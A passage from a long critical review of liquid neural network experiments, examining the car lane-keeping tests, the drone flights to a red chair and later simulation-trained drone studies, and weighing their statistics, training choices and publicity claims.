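The open-loop test, which Hasani calls passive, used recordings of people driving around Boston on highways, local streets and residential roads, in dry, wet and snowy weather. The team removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the recordings because it considered them ambiguous. Hasani gives the amount of data as about five hours in one passage and 94 minutes in another. He also gives 94 minutes as the length of a separate set of recordings from the test track.

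The team divided the recordings into ten equal parts, trained each network on nine and tested it on the tenth. They did this ten times, testing on a different part each time. They set aside some of the training data to decide when to stop training. The table shows some of the squared errors, with the standard deviation across the ten tests after the ± sign.

| Network | Training error | Test error |
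|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 0.19 | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
| NCP, 19 neurons | 0.43 | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons, 95% sparse | 0.29 | 3.25 ± 3.93 |
| LSTM, 19 neurons | 0.16 | 3.38 ± 4.48 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.14 | 3.39 ± 4.39 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 0.23 | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
| CNN | 1.41 | 4.28 ± 4.63 |
| NCP, fully connected | 2.41 | 5.18 ± 4.19 |
| NCP, randomly wired | 2.12 | 5.19 ± 5.43 |

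The LSTM did best, but its lead of 0.05 over the NCP is much smaller than the variation between tests. Hasani attributes this variation to a few very large errors, which dominate the average because errors are squared. The six best networks in the table are practically indistinguishable. All networks were tested on the same ten parts, so comparing them part by part would be more informative than comparing these averages.

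The NCP matched the LSTM with few synapses, but the LSTM can also be made small. Removing 95% of its connections left about 1,230 synapses and raised its error only from 3.17 to 3.25. A network can therefore be small without losing much accuracy even if it doesn't use liquid neurons. The sparse LSTM never drove the car, so its resistance to noise is unknown.

The networks in the last two rows test the worm-inspired wiring by keeping the liquid neurons but connecting them differently. Both had about five times the layered NCP's error even on their training data. That error varied widely between training runs (by ±3.44 and ±2.93), so training probably went well on some parts and badly on others. This is good evidence that the layered wiring made these liquid neurons easier to train. The results don't show whether ordinary neurons would also benefit, since the sparse CT-RNNs and LSTMs in the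 test did not use that wiring.

### Eleven laps per network

For the closed-loop test, the team used a 2015 Toyota Prius V on a private road system in a forest. They brought the car to 4.47 m/s (16 km/h) and handed the steering to one of the four networks for one counterclockwise lap of the outermost path. Whenever the car left the road, the researchers steered it back and counted a crash.

Each network drove five laps with clean images and two at each of three noise levels, for 11 laps per network and 44 in total. However, the caption of the crash chart gives three runs per noise level instead of two.

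The noise was a random number added to each pixel value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The numbers had an average of zero and a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 (standard deviations of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55). At the highest level, about a third of mid-grey pixels would end up darker than black or brighter than white. The road remains visible because neighbouring pixels receive different random numbers, which partly cancel out when averaged. A filter that averages 5 by 5 pixels reduces the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.11. All four networks received the same noise pattern.

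According to Hasani, the NCP was much less likely to leave the road than the other networks as the noise increased. The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded driving but drove badly when the images were disturbed. In both incidents he illustrates at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the CNN left the road, while the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on it.

Hasani shows the crashes for each network and noise level in a bar chart, whose axis runs to 25, but gives no exact counts in the text. Each network drove five laps with clean images and two at each noise level, but he does not state the length of a lap, so readers cannot calculate crashes per kilometre. Lechner and colleagues have published the data from these drives, so others could recount the crashes.

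Even if the counts were exact, twenty crashes in two laps could come from a single weakness and should not count as 20 independent failures. A network that leaves the road at one bend, and is then put back on it with the same noise, is likely to fail at the next similar bend. Two laps per noise level also give little indication of how much the result would vary on another day.

### A road the networks already knew

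The team would have preferred to train each network once and use the same data for both tests, but no network trained on public roads drove well on the private track, where the roads were narrower and had no lane markings. For the closed-loop test, the researchers therefore recorded 94 minutes of a person driving on the track and trained all four networks on these recordings alone. They used three quarters of the recordings for training and the rest for validation. They left out the public-road data because there was enough of it to outweigh the track data.

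Every network had learned from a human driver on the road system where the team then tested it, so the laps did not test it on unfamiliar scenery or road geometry. The team deliberately changed only the noise. Light and weather may also have differed between the recordings and the test laps, but the team did not vary them systematically.

The study included one real change of road, from public streets to the private track, and none of the designs performed well after it. The NCP may have performed better than the rest, but the team published no figures for this. The change was severe because the track lacked the lane markings that public roads usually have.

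The claims made for the network are broader. In his conclusion, Hasani writes that NCPs can proficiently control a vehicle "on previously unseen environments". Lechner and colleagues claim "superior generalizability" in their abstract. IST Austria says the system can handle new situations after training on many hours of driving around Boston. It then describes the test on a real car without mentioning the recordings from the track, so a reader could easily conclude that a network trained in Boston had driven an unfamiliar road. The strongest evidence for generalisation to new stretches of road is the open-loop test, in which the NCP did about as well as the LSTM.

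A network's weights change throughout training, so the team had to choose which version to put in the car. According to the thesis, they used the version with the lowest error on the validation recordings. But according to the team's own description of its code, the researchers chose the weights by hand, balancing low validation error against how well they expected each version to generalise. When two versions had similar errors, they preferred the one from earlier in training.

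| Network | Training passes before the chosen version | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12 | 5.58 | 3.70 |
| CT-RNN | 34 | 1.77 | 4.62 |
| NCP | 55 | 1.15 | 5.09 |
| CNN | 12 | 5.58 | 6.44 |

Preferring an earlier version is a common and reasonable way to avoid overfitting, and nothing suggests that the team used it to favour the NCP. But it leaves room for judgement, and the chosen versions range from 12 to 55 passes through the data. The team also tested only one set of weights per design. Retraining a design from different random starting values can produce a network that drives better or worse, so the laps are better evidence about the four trained networks than about the four designs.

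The LSTM again had the lowest error on recorded frames, this time on the same road system where it later drove badly under noise. The LSTM and the CNN have identical training errors, which may be a copying mistake.

### Where the resistance to noise may come from

Hasani gives a reason to expect the liquid network to do better than an LSTM, whose long memory lets it learn links between the present steering command and events far in the past. He argues that such links are likely to be coincidences in the data, because drivers do not need images from more than a few seconds ago to stay in a lane. In a liquid network, the training signal fades quickly going back in time, which is usually a drawback but could help here.

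The training procedure weakens this explanation. All the recurrent networks learned from clips of 16 frames, which last 0.53 seconds. An LSTM trained on such short clips has no opportunity to learn a link that spans several seconds. A more likely problem is that its memory drifts during a lap to values that never occurred in a half-second clip. The team anticipated this and limited the internal states of the LSTM and the CT-RNN to between −5 and 5. Old inputs lose their influence on a liquid neuron and its state is bounded, so it may be better suited to running for much longer than it did in training.

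Memory also helps against noise that changes from frame to frame, because a neuron that changes slowly averages over several frames. The example neuron from earlier, which keeps 86% of its state per frame when its input is strong, would reduce the standard deviation of such noise to about 27% of the original. This smoothing adds a delay of roughly 0.2 seconds. The test car travels 0.9 m in that time, but a car on a motorway at 30 m/s would travel 6 m, so the delay mattered less in the slow test than it would at motorway speed. A CT-RNN smooths its input in the same way, which may be why it also survived the two incidents that Hasani illustrates. But smoothing alone does not explain why the NCP had fewer crashes than the CT-RNN.

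Some effects of noise do not average out across frames. The convolutional layers set negative values to zero, so noise that is equally often positive and negative becomes a positive offset. For a filter whose output would otherwise be zero, this offset is about 40% of the standard deviation of the noise that reaches it. The offset can push the features in the same direction in every frame and produce a constant steering error, which can take a car out of its lane. More memory in the control part would not remove this error, so the convolutional front end must also affect how well the network handles noise.

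The front ends had the same layout but different weights, because each learned together with its own control part. The learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step, was 0.0005 throughout the LSTM, CT-RNN and CNN. In the NCP it was 0.001 in the control part and 0.000025 in the front end, 20 times lower than in the other networks. Hasani reports that the NCP benefited from this arrangement. He chose the settings informally, using the public-road recordings, without searching all the possibilities.

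A front end that changes more slowly during training may develop filters that respond differently to noise. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the liquid neurons, because no rival network drove the track with the same slow front end. Lechner nevertheless calls the resistance to noise "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture" in IST Austria's release. In MIT CSAIL's version of the release, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, his co-author Alexander Amini says that the front end "has nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle". But training adjusted the front end using only the steering error.

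In the MIT release, François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google who was not an author of the article, instead credits the network's simplicity with making it more robust. The closed-loop test did not examine this explanation either. Doing so would have required driving NCPs of several sizes, or at least the 19-neuron LSTM from the open-loop test, on the same track with the same noise.

Hasani also measured how sharply each neuron's activity changed between frames, and found the smoothest activity in the NCP. This fits the idea that the network filters out brief disturbances. However, the comparison depends on the range of values each kind of neuron can take, and a neuron can change smoothly while holding the wrong value. Hasani also found that the NCP's saliency maps changed less under noise. Both findings are consistent with better driving, but neither identifies its cause.

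### One task inside a larger system

The network's only output was the curvature of the path. It could not brake or accelerate, and the car moved at a speed the researchers had chosen. The team removed crossings, lane changes and congestion from the public-road recordings, and on the track the network followed one fixed path. It therefore never had to choose a route, give way or slow down for another vehicle.

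Lechner and colleagues present this narrowness as part of the design. They propose small networks for "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system". According to Synced, working systems typically have a large convolutional network that processes the images and many smaller networks that each use its output for one task. An NCP could be one of these smaller networks, keeping the car in its lane while other parts handle speed, obstacles and the route.

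The proposal is sensible for lane keeping because engineers could test or replace one small network without redesigning every other part. But the experiment supports it only indirectly. The car's front end learned only to help with steering, so it could devote all 32 features to that task. In a complete system, the same image layers would have to serve many tasks, and the team did not test an NCP with a shared front end.

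Dividing the work also means that some other part of the system must recognise a junction or a blocked lane and take over from the lane-keeping network in time. The team removed these situations from its public-road data. Bojarski and colleagues also expect their steering network to be combined with other components, such as additional sensors and maps, but they warn that hand-designed interfaces between the stages of a driving system can lose information that later stages need. Training an NCP together with its front end avoids this problem at the 32 features passed between them. The problem could still arise between the steering network and the rest of the system, a connection that the private-track laps did not include.

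## The liquid-network drones that flew to a red chair

The 19-neuron network drove only on roads where it had learned to steer, so its laps did not test how well a liquid network works in a new place. In 2023, Chahine and colleagues, including Lechner and Hasani, tested this by training networks on drone flights in a wood, then using them to fly the drone over a campus lawn and a brick patio with no further training.

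In the basic task, the drone started about 10 m from a red camping chair. The network had to bring it within 2 m and keep the chair in the centre of the camera image for 10 seconds. A flight failed if the chair left the image and did not return, or if the drone did not arrive within 30 seconds. The team chose a chair because it is large enough to fill much of the image while the drone is still at a safe distance.

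### From a pilot's flights to a trained network

A human pilot flew the drone around the wood in summer, autumn and winter, visiting five targets in each run. The targets included the chair, a storage box and a radio-controlled car. The networks received the camera images and the pilot's commands, but no information about what the target was. Parts of the recordings are ambiguous, because a pilot looking for the next target may turn either way in front of the same trees. The team therefore added the five approaches from each run to the training data as separate sequences.

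During training, the software also shifted the brightness of each image sequence by a random amount, up to 40% of the maximum pixel value, and multiplied its contrast and colour saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. It kept these values the same throughout a sequence, much as the light stays roughly the same during one flight. It added faint random noise to every image.

The software makes a training sequence from a single image of the target. It cuts out a window in which the target is off-centre, then moves the window to centre the target and shrinks the window, enlarging each cut-out to the full image size. Played in order, the cut-outs look like a video from a drone that turns towards the target and approaches it. Still images of the centred target, paired with a zero-velocity command, make up 20–35% of each sequence, so the network also learns to stop.

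No pilot flew these sequences, so a formula supplied the commands. For yaw, the rotation to the left or right, it was:

yaw = 0.01 × horizontal distance of the target from the image centre, in pixels

The command is 0.5 when the chair is 50 pixels from the centre, 0.1 at 10 pixels and zero at the centre. The up-down command follows the same rule with the vertical distance. The forward command is proportional to the size of the window, so the drone slows as the target grows in the image. This is proportional control, the first term of a PID controller. The networks learned partly from a human pilot and partly from a conventional controller that had the target's exact position in the image.

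The synthetic sequences made the training set more than 2.5 times as big, so they accounted for at least 60% of it. They also supplied examples of recovery, which recordings of a skilled pilot tend to lack. The horizontal offsets ranged from 10 to 70 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, so the largest was a little over half the distance from the centre to the edge. Commands to the left and right balanced out, so a network could not lower its error by favouring one side.

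The team first trained each network on the uncut runs, the separate approaches and the synthetic sequences for all targets. They then fine-tuned it, continuing the training only on approaches to one target and new synthetic sequences of that target, which for the test flights was the chair. The flights therefore tested the networks in unfamiliar places, but with an object they had been specifically trained to find.

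All six designs in the comparison had a convolutional front end with the same layout. The two liquid networks were an NCP, built from LTC neurons, and a CfC, which here had the same kind of sparse four-layer wiring. The ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE, which combines a gated recurrent unit with a differential equation, also work in continuous time. The other two were an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which processes a stretch of recent frames together instead of carrying a memory forward. For each design, the team ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one with the lowest error on recorded data.

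### Forty flights in each of four places

Each network flew 40 times in each of four places, for a total of 960 flights on a real drone. The first place was the spot in the wood where the pilot had recorded the training flights, and the second was a neighbouring part of the same wood. The third was a lawn with a few trees, but also buildings, windows and large reflective metal structures. The fourth was a patio, where the team put other chairs of various sizes and colours near the target, including red ones. The table shows the share of successful flights.

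| Network | Training wood | Neighbouring wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC did best of the networks in both urban places. It succeeded in 36 of 40 flights on the lawn, two more than in the training wood, and in 27 of 40 on the patio. A failure in this table means that the drone lost the chair or did not reach it in time, so the figures do not count crashes.

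The TCN failed in 37 of 40 flights at the spot where it had learned the task, and the GRU-ODE failed in half. Neither had learned the task reliably, so their poor results elsewhere are weak evidence of how well their designs generalise. The ODE-RNN reached the chair in 82.5% of flights in the neighbouring wood but only 17.5% on the lawn, so a differential equation inside the network does not by itself make it robust to new scenery.

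The LSTM and the ODE-RNN both did better in the neighbouring wood than at the training spot, the ODE-RNN by 20 percentage points, although the training spot should have been easier. Differences in light and wind probably account for part of this. Chahine and colleagues balanced the starting positions so that the chair appeared equally often on the left, in the centre and on the right for every network, but they don't describe balancing light or wind. If one network had flown mostly at noon and another late in the afternoon, the difference in sunlight could account for part of the gap between them.

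### "Exclusive to liquid networks"

Chahine and colleagues write in their abstract that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks", in both their differential-equation and closed forms. Kao, one of the co-authors, had made the same claim eleven months earlier in an MIT thesis, *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks* (2022).

The lawn results contradict the claim that the robustness is exclusive to liquid networks. If it were, both liquid forms, the NCP and the CfC, should clearly have beaten the LSTM, but only the CfC did. The LSTM reached the chair in 25 of 40 flights and the NCP in 23. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the LSTM is better.

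On the lawn and patio combined, the CfC succeeded in 63 of 80 flights, the NCP in 44 and the LSTM in 36. The NCP, also a liquid network, was closer to the LSTM than to the CfC. The flights support only the narrower claim that the trained CfC was considerably more reliable in these two unfamiliar places than any of the other trained networks.

Chahine and colleagues say that liquid networks lead the front end to learn better image filters during training, and that they capture causes. The CfC's lead over the NCP is also awkward for the second explanation, because the causal argument is weaker for the CfC. The image-filter explanation is easier to test. The team could attach the CfC's trained front end to a new LSTM and train only the LSTM. If the new network flew well on the patio, the image features would explain most of the CfC's success. The sparse wiring is a third possible explanation,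 since both liquid networks had it and their rivals did not.

The university's publicity claimed more than the article did. *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, an announcement by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, contrasts liquid networks with networks that learn only during training, because a liquid network's parameters "can change over time". In these flights, training had ended and the weights stayed the same. The neurons' states changed from frame to frame, as they do in any recurrent network, and so did the NCP's time constants.

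In the announcement, the project's leader, Daniela Rus, also talks about teaching a drone to find an object in a summer forest and then using the network in winter. But the training images already included winter, and none of the flight tests measures the effect of the season separately.

The announcement also includes more cautious statements. Hasani calls the test scenarios "controlled and straightforward". Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London who was not an author of the article, finds the performance remarkable but says its wider importance depends on whether other experiments confirm it. The group returned to the question in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024).

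Five of the article's authors may also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The MIT Technology Licensing Office offers licences for a system that flies or drives to a target using camera images. Its listing, *Sparse Closed-form Liquid Neural Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Edge Robots*, names the five as researchers and shows a US patent as pending.

### Farther away, rotated and half hidden

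Liquid networks showed their clearest advantage when the team started the drone farther from the chair. These flights took place in the training wood, so the scenery was familiar, but the chair stood in the shade and was hard to see against the sky, trees and tarmac. Each network flew ten times from each distance.

| Network | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 100% | 90% | 20% |
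| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| LSTM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE-RNN | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| GRU-ODE | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| TCN | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 m, the CfC succeeded in nine of its ten flights and the NCP in five of ten, while the LSTM lost the chair every time. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with so few flights. The synthetic sequences cannot explain it either, because enlarging a cut-out only makes the chair look bigger, so they gave no network practice with a smaller one. At 30 m, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once, which is too few successes to rank them. Even the CfC failed in eight of ten flights, so it is of little practical use at that distance.

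The table includes the article's 5% success rate for the TCN at 10 m, but the stated ten flights can only give multiples of 10%. The team may have flown the TCN more often, since one success in 20 flights would give 5%, or the figure may be a misprint. Neither possibility affects the comparison between liquid networks and the LSTM.

Two further tests on the lawn changed the chair. The team first turned it 90° and 180° from upright, then restored it and hung a black curtain down the middle to hide half of it. Chahine and colleagues report most of the results as changes from each network's rate with the normal chair, so readers need the lawn column above to calculate the absolute rates.

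When the chair was turned by 90°, the CfC lost about a tenth of its successes, but its success rate stayed above 80%. The NCP lost about 40% of its successes and fell to roughly 35%, while the LSTM lost half and fell to about 31%, so those two were again nearly equal. At 180°, both liquid networks performed almost as well as with the upright chair, while the LSTM stayed at half its normal rate. The GRU-ODE succeeded only once at the two angles combined.

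The curtain hurt the CfC more than the NCP, the reverse of the previous test. The NCP did slightly better than with the whole chair, while the CfC lost about 30% of its successes and fell to a 60% success rate, close to the NCP's. The LSTM lost about 60% of its successes and fell to about 25%. The ODE-RNN stayed at its normal rate of only 17.5%. Robustness to one change in the chair's appearance therefore did not predict robustness to another, even when comparing the two liquid networks.

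### Several chairs and a moving one

In a longer test, which the article calls hiking, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn. A blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of other makes stood nearby as distractions. The CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM 6. The TCN and the GRU-ODE reached the first chair in fewer than 45% of runs and never reached the second. The article describes the weather both as extremely bright sunlight with glare on the chairs and as a cloudy day that did not distort their colours, so it is unclear how much the light added to the difficulty.

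A separate program, written by the team, switched the drone from one chair to the next. It checked the network's saliency map for a large bright patch, used as a sign that the chair was about 2 m away. When it found one, it took over from the network and made the drone climb 1.6 m, so that the first chair left the image and the next one could come into view. The network only had to repeat the approach it had learned, not plan the route. A network with a diffuse saliency map could fail this test even if it flew well, because the program would never detect that the drone had arrived.

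The hike results are close to what the success rates on the lawn predict. The CfC succeeded in 90% of runs on the lawn and the LSTM in 62.5%. With the same chance of success at each of the three chairs, the CfC would complete the hike in 73% of runs and the LSTM in 24%. The observed rates were 70% and 30%. The results therefore confirm the gap between these two networks under different conditions, but they give little new evidence about longer tasks.

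The team also placed three chairs at the corners of a triangle with 10 m sides and programmed the drone to turn 120° after each one. The CfC, the only network to fly this course, completed four laps and reached 12 chairs before the team stopped it. Chahine and colleagues conclude that it could go on indefinitely. However, a network with a 90% success rate per chair would reach 12 in a row in about 28% of attempts, so this single run does not rule out a 10% failure rate.

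In the moving-target test, the team moved a chair between six points on a figure of eight and gave the drone time to react after each move. On the lawn, the CfC followed the chair to an average of 8.8 points and the LSTM to 5.8. These averages leave out flights in which the network never started following the chair, so a network that followed it in only one of ten flights, but reached nine points, would score higher than one that followed it in every flight and averaged six.

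On a sports field with glaring sun and strong wind, only the two liquid networks (the CfC and the NCP) and the LSTM ever started following the chair. Once they did, the liquid networks got only slightly further than the LSTM. The CfC's advantage on the field came mostly from finding the chair, which it did more than twice as often as the LSTM or the NCP.

### Disturbed recordings

The offline stress tests measured how much a network's commands changed when its images changed. The team fed each network ten recorded flights, five from the training wood and five from an urban test, then the same flights with added noise or altered brightness, contrast or saturation. They added up the commanded velocities from each version to get two imaginary flight paths and measured the distance between the end points. If darker images raised the commanded forward speed by 0.1 m/s for ten seconds, the end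 points would be 1 m apart.

The CfC's paths moved least under all four kinds of change. The NCP also did well with noise, brightness and contrast, but changes in saturation affected it more.

This test measures consistency, and consistent commands can still be wrong. A network that always commanded the same velocity, whatever the images showed, would get a perfect score. Because the test is open-loop, the imaginary paths also become less realistic the longer they run, so the team used only the first 40% of each recording. The training software had already varied the same properties as all four changes in the test. The results therefore show how well each network learned from that variation, and are weaker evidence about changes that nobody anticipated.

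### What the drone did not have to do

The flights were easier than the phrase "navigating unseen environments" suggests. The chair was in view at the start of every basic flight, so the network never had to search for it. The way to the chair was also open, so the network did not have to avoid obstacles. It had to recognise the chair and keep it centred while approaching.

The drone's hardware handled much of the flying. A quadcopter tilts to accelerate forwards, which would tilt a camera fixed to its frame and make the chair jump upwards in the image. This drone's camera was on a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancels such movements, so the network received a steady picture. The manufacturer's flight controller ran the inner control loop, which kept the drone level, and the network had to correct for the drone's drift across the image in wind. Controlling the rotors directly would be much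 harder, and these flights did not test how well a liquid network would do it.

Chahine and colleagues describe choosing one final model for each design, so they appear to have tested only one set of weights per design, as in the car study. Forty flights therefore give a fair estimate of how reliable those weights are in one place, but not of how reliable the design is. The search for settings adds to the uncertainty because it picked the models by their error on recorded data, and it may have found an unusually good CfC or an unusually poor LSTM. Training each design five times and flying each version eight times would take the same 40 flights per design and would show how much the result depends on luck in training.

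### A detector and a proportional rule

The experiment compared the six designs only with one another, and all six learned to turn pixels directly into velocities. An engineer with the same task would probably try something simpler first. An object detector, a network that marks where a given object is in an image, would find the chair, and a conventional controller would turn the drone in proportion to the chair's distance from the centre of the image. The team already had a formula for such a controller, which it used for the synthetic sequences, but it did not fly a drone with the controller and a detector combined.

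Chahine and colleagues explain that they wanted to find out whether a network can work out the task, the scene and the object from demonstrations alone. Training a detector normally requires people to draw boxes around the object in many images, and the team had decided not to use labelled data of this kind. This is a reasonable choice for studying what a network can learn without labels.

However, the training still depended on knowing where the target was in the source images. To make a synthetic sequence, the software has to move its window to the centre of the target, and the formula for the commands needs the target's distance from the middle of the image. Someone therefore had to mark the target's position or choose images in which it was obvious. The networks learned from commands calculated from these positions, though they never received the positions directly. The team needed positions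 for only a relatively small sample of images, which took much less work than labelling every frame.

A few months later, some of the same researchers, including Chahine and Rus, built a system of the simpler kind. *Follow Anything* (Maalouf, Jadhav and colleagues, 2023) combines large pretrained image models with a controller that moves a drone in proportion to an object's distance from the image centre. A user can specify the object with a click, a picture or a few words, and the system needs no flight demonstrations. In four tests, each with a different combination of detector and controller, the drone followed a ground robot for more than four minutes. The average distance between their paths was 11 to 19 cm, measured from each point on the drone's path to the nearest point on the robot's, so it does not include how far the drone lagged behind.

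These figures cannot replace the missing comparison because the task was different. The camera pointed straight down, the drone kept a fixed height and heading, and a laptop-class graphics processor on the ground did the image processing. In one set of still images, the version of the detector that drew the best outlines found a toy car every time but a small drone only about half the time. On a patio with several red chairs, a detector might well pick the wrong one.

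The comparison would still show which part of the task is hard. If a detector and a proportional rule reached the chair on the patio in 38 of 40 flights, the CfC's 27 would look weak, because engineers could solve the task with standard parts. If they reached it only 20 times because the detector confused the chairs, the CfC's result would be impressive, and the main problem would be recognising the right chair. Chahine and colleagues have published their code and training data, so another group could train a detector on the same images without repeating the pilot's flights.

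## Later tests of liquid controllers, by their authors and by others

In 2023, Alessio Lomuscio said that the wider importance of the chair flights depended on whether other experiments confirmed their results. Four of the researchers behind those flights have since flown liquid networks on a related task and again found that they performed much better than an LSTM. Other authors tested or surveyed liquid networks in five works from 2025 and 2026, but none flew a camera-guided drone to a target. Among these studies, the only new camera flights that support the original claim therefore come from the group that made it.

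### From phone photographs to a campus lawn

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained their controllers entirely in simulation. They took 430 photographs of an indoor flight room with a phone and built a three-dimensional model from them using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from any viewpoint. They added a red sphere and a blue sphere and linked the model to a physics simulator, so that a simulated drone received photorealistic images as it moved.

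In the task, the drone approaches a sphere, stops in front of it, and turns left if it is red or right if it is blue. A PID controller that knew the sphere's exact position flew the demonstrations. Each one began with the sphere at the edge of the image, so the recordings include many recoveries from a poor starting position. The team varied the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the images but never changed the room.

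The liquid networks were CfCs with 34 neurons. Their recurrent part had 12,300 parameters, and the LSTM's had 25 times as many, 308,000. Each followed a convolutional front end with 103,700 parameters, so the complete LSTM controller had only about 3.5 times as many parameters as the complete liquid one.

Quach and colleagues trained three CfCs on the same flights, sampled at different rates. They trained one on a steady 3 frames per second, another on a steady 9, and the third on frames at random intervals, equivalent to rates between 1 and 10 per second. They trained the LSTM on 3 frames per second, close to the 2.6 that the real drone's computer could process.

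The table shows how the four networks did. In the plain simulator, which has no photorealistic images, the team trained separate versions and counted how many targets each passed in a row, up to 100. The next two columns give success at a single target, first in 100 simulated runs and then in 40 real flights in the same room. The last column covers 40 flights on an outdoor lawn.

| Network and training rate | Plain simulator: targets in a row | Photorealistic simulator | Real room | Lawn |
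|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, 1–10 per second | 56.1 | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 per second | 83.4 | 79% | 55% | – |
| CfC, 9 per second | 2.3 | 64% | 55% | – |
| LSTM, 3 per second | 1.4 | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

On the lawn, a network trained only on images of one simulated room succeeded in 20 of 40 flights, in sunlight and with flat cardboard disks in place of the spheres. The LSTM failed all 40. In a single demonstration elsewhere on the campus, the CfC also flew past five targets in a row. The simulator used the dynamics of a tiny quadcopter, whereas the real drone was a large commercial model. The manufacturer's flight controller probably compensated for much of that difference, since the networks only had to command velocities.

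However, the two networks on the lawn differed in more than their neurons. The CfC had trained on irregular intervals and received the elapsed time with each frame, while the LSTM had neither advantage. The fairest comparison is between the CfC and the LSTM that both trained at 3 frames per second and flew in the real room. The CfC succeeded in 22 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 5, a gap far too large to be chance. The CfC trained on irregular intervals succeeded in 30, which suggests that this training helped, though the evidence is weaker.

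The simulators were a poor guide to which CfC would fly best in the real room. The CfC trained at 3 frames per second did best in the plain simulator but was well behind in the photorealistic one. The CfC trained at 9 frames per second rarely got past its second or third target in the plain simulator, yet it tied with the 3-frame version in the real room.

A result in the appendix limits what the lawn flights show about unfamiliar scenery. When Quach and colleagues ran the networks trained on the plain simulator's images in the photorealistic simulator, success at the first target fell to between 3% and 23%. The CfC trained on irregular intervals did worst because it failed to start its turns. Using liquid neurons was therefore not enough to transfer the skill from crude graphics to realistic images, and the team concludes that photorealism is crucial. It adds that large gaps between training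 and reality still call for domain randomization.

### The same design, trained five times

In this study, the team trained each design five times and tested all five versions in the plain simulator. These tests showed how much a result depends on luck in training, which neither the car study nor the chair flights did. The team flew only the version of each design with the lowest error on validation data.

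The team tested whether the LSTM merely lacked information about time by giving it the elapsed time as an extra input and also training it on irregular intervals. The table shows the average number of consecutive targets each trained version passed. Each column is sorted from best to worst, so entries in the same row are not matched pairs.

| Version | CfC | LSTM with elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
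| Best | 94.4 | 9.9 |
| Second | 94.2 | 9.8 |
| Third | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Worst | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 41.1 | 6.0 |

Quach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the architecture. Their averages support this, but nearly all of the CfC's lead comes from two excellent training runs. A typical CfC was hardly better than a typical LSTM, with a median of 7.2 against 6.2. If both designs were equally likely to produce an excellent network, both excellent networks would be CfCs 22% of the time. The LSTM also kept the settings that the team had tuned for its original version, which lacked the extra input.

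Counting targets in a row exaggerates differences between good networks. A network that succeeds at each target with probability *p* passes an average of p/(1 − p) targets before it fails, if the course is long enough. That is about 7 targets at a success rate of 88%. At 99.9%, the network would pass about 95 of 100 targets. The difference between 7 and 94 in the table could come from a difference of only 12 percentage points in the success rate at each target.

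A test with a single target reversed the ranking. The team placed the target in a corner of the first image, the hardest starting position, and ran each trained version 100 times. The LSTM without elapsed time as an input succeeded in 95% of runs on average, and its worst version succeeded in 80%. The CfC trained on irregular intervals averaged 89%. The CfC trained at 3 frames per second averaged 74%, and one of its five versions never succeeded.

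The LSTM's problem in the plain simulator therefore seems to begin after the first target. If it succeeded at each target 95% of the time, it would pass about 19 in a row on average, but the version the team first tested averaged 1.4. Every demonstration ended after one turn, so a second approach in the same run was new to all the networks, and their memories still held traces of the first. Clearing the LSTM's memory after each turn would show whether those traces caused the problem. They cannot fully explain its failures in the real flights, which occurred even with a single target.

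### Starting positions mattered as much as neurons

In another experiment in the same appendix, the team kept the CfC design fixed and changed where the target appeared at the start of each training demonstration. In the original data, it started at the edges of the image. In a second set, the starting positions covered an area half as wide and half as high, so the target never began near the edges. In a third set, the starting positions were spread evenly over the whole image.

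With the narrower range, the five CfCs passed an average of 5.1 targets in a row, compared with 41.1 with the original data. This drop was as large as the one from the CfC to the LSTM with elapsed time, so CfCs trained on too few examples of recovery did no better than the LSTM.

Spreading the positions evenly gave an average of 49.1, slightly higher than the original data. But in the corner test, those networks succeeded in 71% of runs, against 89% for the networks trained on starts from the edges. The averages for the two better data sets are too close to rank, because results varied so widely between training runs. The effect of the narrow range is easier to trust, because none of the five networks trained on it averaged more than about 11 targets.

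These experiments fit the earlier lesson from DAgger and NVIDIA's rotated images that a controller needs training examples of getting back on course. They also cast some doubt on the explanation that liquid networks generalise because of their equation. The original team had designed its demonstrations around recovery, and the equation did not help much without such demonstrations.

Large pretrained image models are another way to handle unfamiliar scenes, since they have learned from a huge variety of pictures. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that navigation systems built on such models are very capable, but rejected them because the models need too much computing to run in real time on a small onboard computer. They did not fly one for comparison.

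### A lidar drone from Shenzhen

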